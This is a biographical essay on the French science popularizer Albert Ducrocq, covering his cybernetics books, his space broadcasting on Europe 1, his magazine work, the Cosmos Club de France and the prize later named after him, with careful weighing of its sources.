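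Ducrocq's hopes also had support on the left. In *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970* (2017), Moatti writes that French Marxists saw machines as freeing workers until the 1980s. He thinks this is probably why they produced little criticism of cybernetics in the human sciences. The communist attacks of the early 1950s had more to do with where cybernetics came from, and they ended when Soviet policy changed in the mid-1950s.

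### Weapons

To explain amplification, Ducrocq described how a candle flame could set off a hydrogen bomb. The flame's light falls on a photoelectric cell, which produces a weak current. Amplifiers and relays strengthen the signal until it can trigger the explosion. A candle gives off roughly 80 joules of heat a second, and the American bomb tested at Bikini in March 1954 released about 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, some 800 trillion times as much.

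It is a vivid example of what de Broglie called triggering, but a poor example of cybernetics as Ducrocq defined it, because no information about the result returns to the flame. It is also a strange choice for a cheerful book. His readers knew what such bombs could do, because the Bikini test had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Wiener withdrew from any research with possible military uses. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which he refused to send one of his wartime papers to an engineer working on guided missiles.

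Wiener differed from Ducrocq in treating military work as a moral question, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Wiener had knowledge that weapons designers wanted, whereas Ducrocq was a journalist with nothing to withhold, and using a bomb as an illustration does not mean approving of it. Johnson finds that the French books present guided missiles and pilotless rockets as facts about modern technology, with little trace of Wiener's doubts. Latil did once write gloomily that the machines in which cybernetics could show all its powers seemed usable only for "œuvres de mort" (works of death).

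### How optimistic the French books were

Johnson concludes that the picture of technology in three books, by Latil, Guilbaud and Ducrocq, is "almost without exception a positive and optimistic one". He compares the three writers to the eighteenth-century *encyclopédistes*, who also hoped to free people by explaining how things work. He adds that this confidence was not entirely typical of post-war attitudes. Ducrocq's other writing on machines gives no reason to change Johnson's judgement.

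Ducrocq's *L'Ère des robots* (1953, 287 pages) has none of the alarm of Béguin's similarly titled 1950 article, "L'âge des robots". The blog post *philidog, miso and more vehicles* calls the book very optimistic about progress and almost completely dismissive of the past. According to the book's flap, humans appeared on earth only in the eighteenth century, apart from some amazing precursors, and before that the planet was "populated with children". The blogger mentions no passage that qualifies this optimism.

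In *Découverte*, Ducrocq deplored the use of workers as links in a loop and pointed out that France was well behind the United States and Britain in computing. More and better machines would solve both problems, so neither complaint is a warning about machines.

### Matter and life

Ducrocq began applying cybernetics to nature before he wrote whole books on the subject. In *L'Ère des robots* he described the universe as a universal machine and the periodic table of the elements as a memory system. In *Découverte* he followed Wiener in defining life as organisation that resists entropy, the tendency of things to become disordered, and he called life the natural realisation of cybernetics. His *Logique de la vie* (1956), which librarians filed under cybernetics and the philosophy of biology, came a year later.

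Ducrocq's larger project was a pair of books under the general title *Cybernétique et univers*. Julliard published *Le Roman de la matière* ("The Novel of Matter") in 1963 and *Le Roman de la vie* ("The Novel of Life") in 1966. *Le Roman des hommes* ("The Novel of Humankind") followed in 1973.

Life is the easier subject for cybernetics. Ducrocq cited the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who had shown that the body keeps its internal environment steady. When the body gets too hot, for example, it sweats and cools down, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room.

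Matter is harder to fit into the theory. The periodic table has no goal and corrects nothing, so it doesn't meet Ducrocq's definition of cybernetic control. Some lifeless things regulate themselves. For example, if the core of a star like the Sun produces too much energy, the core expands and cools, which slows the nuclear reactions. But nobody set the star a target, so the diagram of the ship applies to it only if the captain is left out. Ducrocq could call the whole universe cybernetic only by using the word more loosely than he had in 1955.

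Publishers kept reissuing these books, which is the clearest evidence of how the public received them. In 1970 the paperback series 10/18 brought out both *Le Roman de la matière* and *Le Roman de la vie*, at 7 francs a volume. Librarians catalogued these editions under astronomy, cosmology, biology and the origin of life, but not cybernetics. Ducrocq completely rewrote the second volume for a new edition, whose text is dated 1974. Academic philosophers had taken some notice of him earlier. According to the PhilArchive record for *Le roman de la vie* (1974), the *Revue philosophique* reviewed *Découverte* in 1956.

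By the time the paperbacks appeared, cybernetics had fierce critics in France. In 1967 Raoul Vaneigem, a writer in the radical situationist movement, attacked the "canaille cybernéticienne" (cybernetic rabble) and accused it of helping the state control people. The same year the philosopher Henri Lefebvre invented the "cybernanthrope", a person who admires machines, distrusts strong emotions and wants a life in perfect equilibrium. Moatti lists the men whom Vaneigem called "watchdogs of the future": the economist Jean Fourastié, the philosopher and university administrator Gaston Berger, the railway and nuclear executive Louis Armand, and Abraham Moles, a professor who became president of the French cybernetics society. Ducrocq is not among them. Most of these men helped run the state, its companies or its universities, while Ducrocq was by then applying cybernetics to stars and cells.

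## Space broadcasting, magazines and clubs

Many people who bought Ducrocq's books about matter and life probably already knew his voice from the radio. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The public wanted to know how it could circle the earth without falling down, and Europe 1, a commercial radio station less than three years old, hired Ducrocq to explain. He had been lecturing and writing about space flight since the 1940s, about ten years before most other journalists started.

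### On the air

In their message after Ducrocq's death, Bensoussan and Brachet, the heads of the French space agency, CNES, said that his "unforgettable voice" had accompanied every milestone since Sputnik, including Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961. This is better evidence of his reputation in France than the praise of his friend Jung, who makes the unverifiable claim that Ducrocq became the world authority on space flight and the only person anywhere who could explain it both accurately and clearly.

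Ducrocq became famous as a broadcaster through radio. Jung names the radio station Europe 1 but no television channel. Ducrocq may well have appeared on television as a guest, but none of the tributes mentions him having a programme or a regular role there.

The most personal memories come from *Adieu au maître* (2001), a memoir its author reprinted for Ducrocq's centenary. The author is almost certainly Guy Longueville, a member of Ducrocq's space club, because friends call him Guy and he shares Longueville's speciality, scientific satellites. As a schoolboy he heard Europe 1 interview Ducrocq from his holiday house on the Atlantic coast. He remembers that Ducrocq began every lecture with "Chers amis, bonjour" and made the most abstract ideas simple and useful. He also admired a book in which Ducrocq explained electrical effects through hydraulic ones, a comparison that usually matches voltage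 to water pressure and current to the flow through a pipe.

These memories describe his manner more than the content of his broadcasts. The best clue to how he handled a mission is his work on Luna 9, the Soviet probe that made the first soft landing on the Moon in February 1966. According to Longueville, Ducrocq was the only scientist to calculate that it had braked for 46 seconds, a figure that was later confirmed.

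Longueville does not give the method, but the basic calculation is short. Luna 9 approached at about 2,600 metres a second, and Soviet accounts put the start of braking at a height of about 75 kilometres. If the probe had slowed evenly to almost nothing, it would have averaged 1,300 metres a second and covered the distance in about 58 seconds. But it got lighter as it burned fuel, so the same engine slowed it more and more sharply. The probe therefore stayed fast for longer and arrived sooner.

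The Soviet figure for the time from ignition to touchdown was 48 seconds, so Ducrocq's 46 seconds of braking is about right. Longueville's claim that he alone worked it out is much harder to believe, and no other source makes it. The Jodrell Bank observatory in England was following the probe by radio and picked up its pictures, so its astronomers could certainly have done the same calculation.

### Apollo 11

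On 29 March 1969, less than four months before the Americans won the race to the Moon, Ducrocq titled his magazine column "Les jeux ne sont pas faits" (roughly, "The bets are still open"). Jung finds this inexplicable, because Apollo 9 had just rehearsed the landing manoeuvres successfully in Earth orbit. The headline was less foolish than Jung suggests. Nobody had yet flown the lander near the Moon, which Apollo 10 did in May, and the Soviet Union was building a Moon rocket. Its first flight had failed in February, but the Soviet authorities kept the failure secret.

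When Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, in the early hours of 21 July in France, Ducrocq is supposed to have shouted "L'homme a marché sur la Lune" ("Man has walked on the Moon") on Europe 1. In a piece for the thirtieth anniversary in 1999, Longueville introduces the story with "il paraît que" ("apparently") and uses the conditional "il aurait crié", which marks hearsay in French. Two years later, in his farewell to Ducrocq, he calls the cry "legendary" and states it as fact. Longueville was in the United States that night, watching American television, so he knew of the cry only from others. Ducrocq may well have said it, since it is an obvious thing to shout, but Longueville's two accounts count as a single second-hand source.

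Ducrocq later took part in making *Les Premiers pas de l'homme sur la lune* (1986), a work on how the press covered the Moon landing. It combined newspaper facsimiles with a text prepared by Geneviève Keiffer and the historian Dominique Veillon, and was part of the series "Les Médias et l'événement" ("The Media and the Event").

### The space books

Ducrocq published *La route du cosmos* in late 1957, within three months of Sputnik's launch. The subtitle of *Victoire sur l'espace* (1959) refers to "the lesson of the satellites and of the lunar conquest". In 1959 "lunar conquest" could only mean unmanned probes, such as the Soviet ones that hit the Moon and photographed its far side that autumn. *Plate-forme pour le cosmos* (1962) ran to 365 pages and cost 18 new francs, and *Demain l'espace* followed in 1967.

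According to the summary in a French defence library catalogue, Ducrocq argued in *L'homme dans l'espace* (1961) that the age of satellites was already over and that Gagarin's flight had opened the age of true navigation, in which spaceships would explore the cosmos. He called them "second-generation" craft in the book's subtitle.

The distinction makes sense in terms of his cybernetics. A ship can correct its course, as in his diagram of captain, pilot and helmsman, while gravity determines the path of a simple satellite once the rocket releases it.

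By this standard Gagarin's Vostok was hardly a ship, because it could turn and fire an engine to return to Earth but could not move to a different orbit. Ducrocq was right about where space flight was going, but the first crewed craft to change its orbit was the American Gemini 3 in March 1965, four years after he announced that such ships had arrived.

In *L'homme sur la lune* (1969) he turned from technology to funding, and argued that space had deserved priority over other investments because of its value to humanity. Thirty years later he was bitter about how such decisions were made. Longueville quotes his anniversary article in the magazine *Air et Cosmos*, in which he wrote that pollution, unemployment and costs "did not exist" at the time of Apollo. He added that space projects now went ahead only for financial reasons, and that young people had lost interest because of this.

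This is one of the few gloomy passages by Ducrocq that anyone quotes, and it criticises accountants rather than machines. It is also poor history. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, so costs were already shaping the programme before anyone reached the Moon.

### *Air et Cosmos* and *Le Figaro*

The aviation and space weekly *Air et Cosmos* first appeared in 1963. Longueville says that Ducrocq founded it with Jacques Morisset, but Jung says only that Ducrocq began a three-page space column there when the magazine started. It would be odd for Jung to leave out the founding of a successful magazine, since he lists even minor associations that Ducrocq founded. Ducrocq was certainly a leading contributor from the first year, but only Longueville names him as a co-founder.

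He wrote for the magazine for the rest of his life. *2001 Mars Odyssey* (2001), for instance, came out on 30 March, eight days before the American probe of that name was launched. When he died that October, he was working on a column about communications satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above the same place on Earth. He expected them to grow to about 18 tonnes. As of 2023, the largest commercial one launched weighed about 9 tonnes. Jung says the magazine's editor, Pierre Condom, found the column on Ducrocq's desk on "23 March", which is probably a mistake for 23 October, the day after his death.

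Ducrocq also wrote for *Le Figaro*, which, according to Longueville, covered his death on its front and back pages and in another article inside. This coverage suggests that his work for the paper mattered more than Jung's one short sentence about it implies.

### The Cosmos Club de France

Gagarin came to Paris in October 1963 to speak at UNESCO during an international astronautics congress and to receive a prize endowed by Henri Galabert, a machine-tool manufacturer and friend of Ducrocq. Meeting him deeply impressed Ducrocq, who founded the Cosmos Club de France the same month. According to Longueville, the official launch took place in December at a cinema on the Champs-Élysées. Ducrocq remained the club's president until he died.

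The club's members began by giving lessons on space flight to pupils in the mathematics stream of the last year of school, and in January 1964 the club brought out a bulletin, *Cosmos Jeunes*. It also let young people build things, and one group made a small electric rocket motor called MESEX. A voltage between two graphite electrodes vaporised mercury, and the escaping vapour pushed the motor the other way. Such a push is tiny, so the group hung the motor from a frame like a pendulum, where even a weak force would make it swing. Longueville helped with the tests in a flat near the rue de Rennes in Paris, and recalls that the motor sprayed beads of mercury onto the carpet.

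From 1970 to 1974 club members wrote much of a twelve-volume space encyclopedia. In June 1978 Christian Lardier organised a congress in Lyon that brought together nineteen astronauts and cosmonauts, six of whom had walked on the Moon. In 1979 the club set up a French branch of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, also with Ducrocq as president. In 1983 the club and the European Space Agency held a competition for ideas connected with the Spacelab 1 mission. Philippe Coué won with a plan to light up the Greenwich meridian so that the astronaut Ulf Merbold could see it from orbit. According to Jung, the club's activity declined after 1995 as Ducrocq grew old.

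Jung calls the club a nursery of talent, and several members did go on to careers in aerospace. Alain Dupas and Aline Bats-Chabreuil worked at CNES, Alain Souchier became a director of the company that made engines for the Ariane rocket, and Coué became an engineer at Dassault. But teenagers who tested rocket motors in their free time were likely to become engineers anyway, so Longueville's story is better evidence of Ducrocq's influence. He never became a scientist, but he credits Ducrocq with his taste for mathematics, though he says he was very bad at it. He also used one of Ducrocq's books on the chemical elements in his work finding uses for beryllium and copper.

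### Offices and honours

Ducrocq taught mathematics at the business school HEC from 1962 to 1965 and then taught at Sciences Po. He became president of the French meteorological society in 1986, vice-president of an institute for the history of space in 1999 and honorary president of the Association Planète Mars in 2000. Jung lists no office in any association of science writers or journalists. This does not prove that Ducrocq held none, but Jung knew these circles well and later brought the president of the aerospace journalists' association onto a prize jury.

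In 2000 he also became president of the Bull institute, named after Fredrik Rosing Bull, the Norwegian inventor whose punched-card machines gave rise to the French computer company Bull. The institute's board called him "their president" when it announced his death in *Le Monde* of 25 October 2001.

Ducrocq's connection with the Prix Grand Siècle is unclear. Longueville says that Ducrocq invited him to the award ceremony in 1969, and that the astronaut Claudie André-Deshays received the prize in 1996. He does not say whether Ducrocq founded, judged or won it. Jung lists more definite honours, including the Légion d'honneur, which Hubert Curien, then research minister, presented in 1991, and a book award from the International Academy of Astronautics the same year for *Notre Ciel*.

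### Obituaries and tributes

Ducrocq's family also placed a notice in *Le Monde* on 25 October, which called him a "journaliste scientifique" who had "rejoined the stars" and did not mention engineering. The paper's own obituary column that day did not include him, and the main obituary in the next day's issue was for the publisher Guy Schoeller. If *Le Monde* published its own article about Ducrocq, it gave him less prominence than *Le Figaro* did.

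About a hundred people attended the funeral at the church of Saint-Augustin in Paris on 26 October. Curien came, but Longueville was upset to see no astronauts and no representatives of the state.

Bensoussan and Brachet wrote in their message that Ducrocq was "the only French person ever to interview Gagarin", but they gave no date, place or broadcast. Ducrocq did meet Gagarin in 1963 and, according to Longueville, again in 1965, so he quite likely interviewed him. It is very doubtful that he was the only French person to do so. Gagarin came to France more than once and spoke in public there, and the French communist daily *L'Humanité* had a correspondent in Moscow. Even Longueville, a young enthusiast without a newspaper job, met Gagarin twice. Jung, who often praises Ducrocq, does not repeat the claim.

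Longueville also credits Ducrocq with the expression "la planète bleue" for the earth, again without giving a date or a text. Ducrocq may have helped popularise it, since he had a large audience when the first colour photographs of the whole earth appeared. Proving that he coined it would require a dated use by him and a search for earlier ones. The idea of a blue earth was older, as the poet Paul Éluard had written in 1929 that the earth was blue like an orange.

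### The Prix Albert Ducrocq

Jung wanted a prize for French speakers who could communicate their knowledge of space with competence, clarity and passion. Curien agreed in May 2002 to chair the jury, which included people from CNES, the aerospace industry and *Air et Cosmos*. Europe 1, *Le Figaro* and *Sciences et Avenir* had all employed Ducrocq, but Jung could not get any of them to take part.

At a congress in Houston that October, Jung heard the astronaut John Young introduce the American television journalist Walter Cronkite as the greatest populariser of space in history. Jung thought the title belonged to Ducrocq, which gave him a further reason to press on.

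The jury gave the prize first to Lardier, in June 2003, and then to Souchier, in September 2004. Both winners were well qualified, but they and several of the jurors had belonged to Ducrocq's club. Longueville, who sat on the jury, says he was largely responsible for his friend Lardier's win.

Four days after the second ceremony, Ducrocq's widow wrote asking the jury to stop awarding the prize, saying she wanted to end on the good impression the winners had made. Curien planned to offer the family a say in choosing future winners, but he died in February 2005 before anything came of it. The jury, chaired by Claudie Haigneré (formerly André-Deshays), tried again in 2006 and planned a third award for the fiftieth anniversary of Sputnik. The family still did not agree, and the prize lapsed. Jung was astonished by their refusal, though he suspected that Ducrocq's many activities had left little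 time for a normal family life.
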